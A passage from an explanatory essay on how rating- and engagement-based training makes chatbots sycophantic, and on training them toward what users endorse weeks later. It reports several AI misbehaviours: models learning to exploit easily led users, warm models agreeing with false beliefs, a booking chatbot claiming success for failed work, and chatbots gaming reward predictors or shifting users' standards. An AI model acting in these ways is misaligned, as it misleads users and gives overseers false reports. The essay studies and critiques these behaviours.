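No real users took part, and a language model playing a gullible patient may be easier to read and to please than a person. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group, but not that any company's training has done so. Some real users are vulnerable, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

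Paid raters offer some protection here because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model can draw on everything they have told it. Personalisation may increase this risk. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a recent paper, proposes training on real conversations with a reward model that accounts for each user's long-term history. That could help a chatbot learn that a user wants blunt answers, or that they are easily led.

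### Warmth and wrong answers

A company can also make its model less reliable without using ratings, by giving users the warmth they like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in that style.

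The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points. The increase depended on what else the user said:

| What the user added to the question | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| That they felt sad | 11.9 points |
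| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |

Warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. If a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model might comfort them and agree.

Retraining can damage a model whatever the new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so the damage seems to come from warmth rather than retraining itself. The researchers suspect that models pick up the human habit of softening the truth to seem kind.

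This complicates the earlier finding that friendliness and flattery have separate effects on users. Training for warmth alone seems to increase agreement too, so a company that wants both warmth and honest disagreement may have to make a deliberate effort to get both. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than these researchers did and may already avoid part of the problem. Messages that combine a factual question with sadness and a false belief may also be rare, though less so on companion apps than elsewhere.

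Ratings are a poor way to detect the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Users notice a warm tone immediately, but many won't find out that a medical answer was wrong until much later, if at all.

### When users can check the work

Assistants have an advantage over companions here because much of what people ask them to do has a right answer. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or check a maths solution against the known answer, and use the result as a reward signal that flattering the user can't improve. Nie and colleagues point out that developers of social chatbots have no such test, because what makes a conversation good is a matter of opinion.

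Business customers can test results too, so some kinds of bad training cost the seller money. An early version of Meta's companion model scored 50.5% on a difficult maths test, compared with 68% for the model it was built from, and also became worse at programming. Meta could accept this because people came to its characters to chat, but a company selling a coding assistant would have lost customers.

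But a check protects users only if it comes before the rating. The simulated customers in the booking experiment gave good ratings when the chatbot claimed success because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. A real traveller would find out at the airport, long after giving a thumbs up. Agents that do longer tasks out of sight have more opportunities to earn good ratings for failed work, unless the developer rewards the completed task rather than the agent's report of it.

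Many people also confide in the same assistants that businesses pay for, and business demand for accurate work doesn't necessarily protect these people. OpenAI kept a sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because it was better at coding. In Ibrahim's experiment, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematical reasoning, and all but the smallest also did on tests of general knowledge. A business that relied on those tests would not have noticed that the warm models were more likely to mislead someone who was sad.

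## Can models be trained on what users endorse later?

In the invented example of the quarrel, a chatbot trained on instant ratings flattered users 98% of the time, while one trained on their judgement a month later did so 27% of the time. Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should aim for something closer to the second chatbot. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every company to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Denton and colleagues want developers to account for how months of use change people. Both papers are proposals, and no developer appears to have published an experiment that trained a chatbot on ratings collected weeks later.

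### Asking again a month later

The most direct method is to ask users, some weeks after a conversation, whether it helped or whether they regret it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies first use the answers only to test models, and train on them after showing that they are reliable. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's mixed romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. But over several weeks, the same reassurance can keep the user from facing the truth, and this harm would not show up in ratings of single replies.

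A developer could train a reward model to prefer whole conversation histories that users later regretted less. Anderson and colleagues expect this to be the slowest option, because each label takes weeks to arrive. A faster option is to train a second model to predict how much regret a user will later report, based on the conversation so far. Each reply is then rewarded by how much it lowers the predicted regret.

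Suppose the predicted rating starts at 60 out of 100 and moves to 64, 61 and 66 after three replies, so the replies earn +4, −3 and +5. A month later the user gives a rating of 70, which adds 4 points and brings the total to 10, the real rating minus the starting prediction. The chatbot can't change the starting prediction, so it still earns the most by getting the highest real rating. But if the developer stops collecting real ratings and relies on the predictions, the chatbot can learn to exploit their errors.

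Follow-up surveys also miss people who leave. Suppose 100 people use a companion, and a month later half are glad they did. If everyone answers, approval is 50%. Now suppose another version upsets 30 of the other 50 so much that they delete the app and ignore the survey. Approval rises to 71% (50 of 70), although this version is worse for users. Sora's six-month promise had the same problem, which a company can fix only by tracking down former users.

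### Crediting one reply for how a month went

How someone's month went depends mostly on things other than a chatbot. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. The table applies this formula to a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and a similar one to a rare harm.

| What the developer wants to detect | Answers needed in each group |
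|---|---|
| A new version changes later ratings by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |
| A new version raises a serious harm from 1 in 1,000 users to 1.5 in 1,000 | About 78,000 |
| One reply out of 600 that month causes 1/600 of the 0.05 change | About 2.3 billion |

If one user in twenty answers the survey, even the first row requires 128,000 people in each group. A large company can manage that, but nobody can manage the last row, so a developer has to pool similar replies and check, for example, whether people who received more flattery were less satisfied later. But those people may have asked for flattery because their month was already going badly. Denton and colleagues similarly point out that people use AI amid many other influences, which makes it hard to trace an outcome to a particular behaviour of the model.

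Randomly giving people different versions of the model solves that problem but is slow. Meta released eight versions of its character model in about nine months, so it would usually have replaced a version before a three-month study of it ended. Denton and colleagues note that long-term evidence generally arrives too late to affect how developers train a model.

### How Google learned to show fewer adverts

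Google had a similar problem with search adverts. Showing more of them brings in more clicks today, but people who see poor adverts learn to ignore the good ones too. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning and then predicted it from data it could collect quickly.

An invented example shows why a short test misleads. Suppose halving the number of adverts immediately cuts clicks by 20%, but people gradually become 30% more willing to click the adverts they still see, with half of the remaining change happening each month. Clicks would be 13% below their starting level after two weeks, 1% above it after three months, and eventually 4% above it. A company that stopped the test after two weeks would keep all the adverts.

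The hard part was separating what people had learned from the direct effect of seeing different adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to do it. In the first, Google showed two groups different adverts for months and then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference that remained came from what people had learned. In the second, Google measured learning while the test was still running. Each day, it compared people who had seen the new adverts for weeks with a fresh random group who saw them only that day.

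Each study took about three months, so Google had very few results to work with. Hohnhold and her co-authors used simple models because a complicated one would have fitted chance patterns. The long-run effect depended mainly on the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they led to, both of which Google could measure quickly. In 2011, Google changed its advert auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold's team reports was good for both users and the business.

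An AI company could do the same with endorsement by running a dozen three-month experiments on models that differ in warmth, flattery or how they end conversations, then asking people whether they were glad they had used the model. It would then look for early measures that predict the answers, such as whether people return with the same problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest some candidates from psychology, including whether a reply invites the user to consider the other person's perspective and whether it offers comfort without agreeing. They say researchers would first have to check these against later outcomes, and long experiments could provide that check.

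These early measures would be most reliable for models like those in the experiments. Google could predict the effects of changing advert quality, but found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict. Training can change a chatbot much more than an engineer changes the number of adverts, so a company would have to keep running long experiments to check whether its early measures still worked.

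Google was also predicting how willing people were to click adverts, and those clicks earn it money. An AI company using the same method would be tempted to predict retention instead of endorsement. That would be a mistake if people keep wanting a companion they like less, as 23% of participants in Kirk's trial did. Participants who felt sadder when their conversations ended were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and this link was stronger with warmer versions. A company that trained on whatever predicts retention might therefore teach its model to make users sadder when conversations end.

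### Plans, limits and breaks

Developers don't need to wait for users' later judgments if users say in advance how they want to use a product. A developer could then reward replies that fit the plan, such as blunt comments for someone who asked for them. Anderson and colleagues propose three roles for users to choose from: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them.

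People may choose badly, though. Someone might pick the coach and, like the gym members, overestimate how willing they will be to make the effort. Others will have a bad week and need comfort they didn't plan for. A naive user may see no reason to change the default. The company therefore still has to ask people later whether they are glad they chose that role.

A model could also help people keep limits they set themselves. If someone wants to stop at eleven, a chatbot could start wrapping up ten minutes earlier, save the unfinished topic for tomorrow and avoid raising a new one, whereas an app blocker would cut the conversation off mid-sentence. The developer could train for this by rewarding conversations that end on time. But a chatbot rewarded only for kept limits might learn to suggest limits so long that almost everyone would keep them, such as five hours. It would be safer to let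 people set the limit outside the conversation and to ask them later whether it was a good one.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, have a system decide when to suggest a break, because users have to set up existing break tools by hand. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of a platform grows while people are interested, heavy use depletes the interest, and use then falls until the interest recovers. If the system replaces a fraction *p* of its recommendations with a suggested break, a person's use settles at

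use = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β) × 1/(1 − p)]

or at zero if this is negative. Here γ is how quickly interest recovers, δ is how quickly use depletes it, α is how quickly use fades when nothing sustains it, and β is how strongly good recommendations sustain it. Use is highest when *p* is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative. For someone with a γ/δ of 10 and an α/β of 0.4, use settles at 6 without breaks. If the system replaces a fifth of its recommendations with breaks, use rises to 6.25. Someone with an α/β above 0.5 should get no breaks at all.

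Saig and Rosenfeld tested their system for suggesting breaks only on simulated users, based on a million real film ratings. It increased long-run use by about 6%. A simple rule that suggested breaks once use passed a fixed threshold did almost as well with the best threshold, but a slightly lower threshold did harm.

The system counts interactions, so it suggests a break only when it predicts that the break will increase the person's long-term use of the platform. A user who wants to stop at eleven to get some sleep might never get that suggestion. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected, which is plausible when people get tired of a product, as Facebook's users did with notifications. It is less plausible for a companion whose users become more attached while enjoying it less. The same approach could instead aim for the amount of use each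 person chose in advance.

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI says it will keep adjusting when these reminders appear so that they "feel natural and helpful". It doesn't say whether it checks that the reminders reduce regret, lateness or even use of ChatGPT.

### Well-being scores and written standards

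A developer could measure how users' lives are going instead of asking their opinion of the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which a company could use to measure the outcome of a long experiment. These questionnaires have no questions about the chatbot, so users can't give it a good score just because they are fond of it. But they may not be sensitive enough to guide training. In Kirk's trial, warmth changed how attached people became within a month without measurably changing their emotional or social health.

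Well-being also has several parts, and a product can improve one while harming another. Denton and colleagues consider four: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first after they began using AI, while their expertise gradually eroded. A survey of their mood might have missed that erosion. A questionnaire also can't determine how much loss of skill is acceptable for each hour saved, so someone would have to decide.

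Written standards let developers train a model without waiting to learn what users endorse later. Experts or company staff describe good behaviour, and people or another AI model score replies against the description. The scores don't come from the user being flattered. OpenAI says more than 90 physicians from over 30 countries helped it write standards for assessing long, complex conversations.

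Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, is the broadest of these standards. Anthropic uses it in training its Claude models. It comes close to making reflective endorsement a rule, since it accepts only the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

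A model following this rule has to guess what the user would endorse, often from a single conversation. Denton and colleagues point out that training on written principles still generally judges replies one at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over months. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise the constitution for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law. Human rights law might settle some disputes, but probably not whether a lonely person's tenth late-night conversation is good for them. Asking users later would at least show whether the model had guessed correctly.

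### Who decides what is good for a user?

The main objection to this approach is that it is paternalistic. Someone who asks for comfort may want exactly that, and a company that trains its chatbot to challenge them replaces their judgement with its own. People and cultures disagree about what a good life is, and a company has no special authority to choose between their views.

Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the well-being mode themselves and could leave it or overrule the chatbot at any time. When the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. They admit that labels and defaults could still steer people. They also consider improving only the settings and leaving training unchanged, but argue that a model trained to please would keep undermining those settings.

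Training on endorsement is less open to the objection than training on a well-being score, because it relies on the user's own judgement. If a user says a month later that they were glad of the comfort, their answer would count in favour of comfort. Training on instant ratings also involves a value judgement, because it counts only what people want in the moment.

Making the mode optional answers the objection but limits how much good the mode can do. The people who would benefit most may not choose it, just as most gamblers don't set a limit on their betting. Making it the default would reach more of them but would be more paternalistic. A default seems easy to justify for small changes, such as stopping a companion from teasing a secret when someone says goodbye, since people could turn the teasing back on if they missed it.

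### Learning to change what people approve of

If a chatbot is trained on whether users approve of it a month later, there is a realistic risk that it could change what they approve of in the meantime. In Kirk's trial, people who talked to the warm versions rated their AI 14 points closer to a friend, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, than people who talked to the cold ones.

Suppose one chatbot leaves people 5 points better off by the standards they started with. Another leaves them 2 points better off but persuades them that having a companion is worth 4 points more than they used to think. A month later, users score the first chatbot 5 and the second 6. Training on these scores would favour the second, even if nobody at the company wanted a persuasive chatbot. Waiting a year for the ratings could make this worse, because the chatbot would have longer to persuade people.

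The company could instead judge the results by the standards users stated at the start. But people can change their minds for good reasons. Someone who was ashamed of talking to a chatbot may find that it helped and stop being ashamed. As a cautious compromise, the company could score each chatbot by both the old and new standards and use the lower score. The first chatbot then gets 5 and the second gets 2. This rule would undervalue some real improvements, but it would remove the reward for merely persuading users to change their standards.

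Companies could also ask people to judge the product after two weeks without it, when its influence might be weaker. Those who miss it might judge it too favorably, so this would work best alongside users' original standards.

### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI says its goal for ChatGPT "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do. It says less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

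The company also publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken this commitment. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach them to violate it. It has released tests based on the document and reports that newer models do better on them, partly because it judges older models by newer rules.

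Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and that people shouldn't return to it out of compulsion. Anthropic also warns that its models may fall short, and says it will report the ways they do. Published rules like these let outsiders test whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines this, cites the April 2025 ChatGPT update as an example of a significant gap, because training made ChatGPT more sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy.

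Outsiders can test how models reply. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each reply sought a relationship. Cheng's team measured how often 11 models sided with the user, and De Freitas's team sent 1,200 goodbyes to companion apps to see which ones discouraged users from leaving. Anyone could repeat such tests after each update, which would make it harder for a company to make its models more flattering or manipulative without people noticing.

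These tests don't show what a company rewards in training, or whether users are glad months later that they used the product. They could also miss a model that manipulates only the few people who are easily led. To check OpenAI's commitment, an auditor would need to see the reward signals, the targets staff work towards and the results of long experiments. Anderson and colleagues ask only that companies state what each mode is optimised for and, after each major update, publish how often it agrees and disagrees with users.

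### Which companies would gain from it

A company that sells a work assistant for a flat fee has the best commercial reason to care about what users think later, because its customers can tell whether the work was good and shorter conversations save it money. OpenAI makes a similar argument that people who find ChatGPT truly helpful will subscribe "for the long haul". But this gives a company a reason to train models that get users to renew, which is different from training them on what users later endorse.

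A companion app funded by adverts or in-app purchases has much less reason to train its models on what users endorse later. Google could afford to show fewer adverts because satisfied users clicked more of the ones that remained. If a companion's users chat for an hour less each evening and are happier for it, the company just loses that hour's revenue. It might still adopt these methods to reduce burn-out, or to find out how clingy a companion can be before it drives customers away.

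A company's size also limits the tests it can run. At its peak, Character.AI had about 280,000 subscribers, and a single test with 128,000 people in each group would have used almost all of them. A company that is losing millions of dollars a month also can't easily wait three months for a result. Smaller companies could use early measures that larger ones had tested, if the larger ones published them.

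Asking users whether they regret their use also carries a legal risk. If a company learns that many do and changes nothing, it has created evidence for anyone who later sues it, so its lawyers may prefer that it never ask. A companion maker with a flat fee and a good product has a reason to ask, because favourable answers from people who used it a year ago, including those who left, would be better advertising than a high retention rate. Customers would have more reason to believe those answers if someone other than the company collected them.
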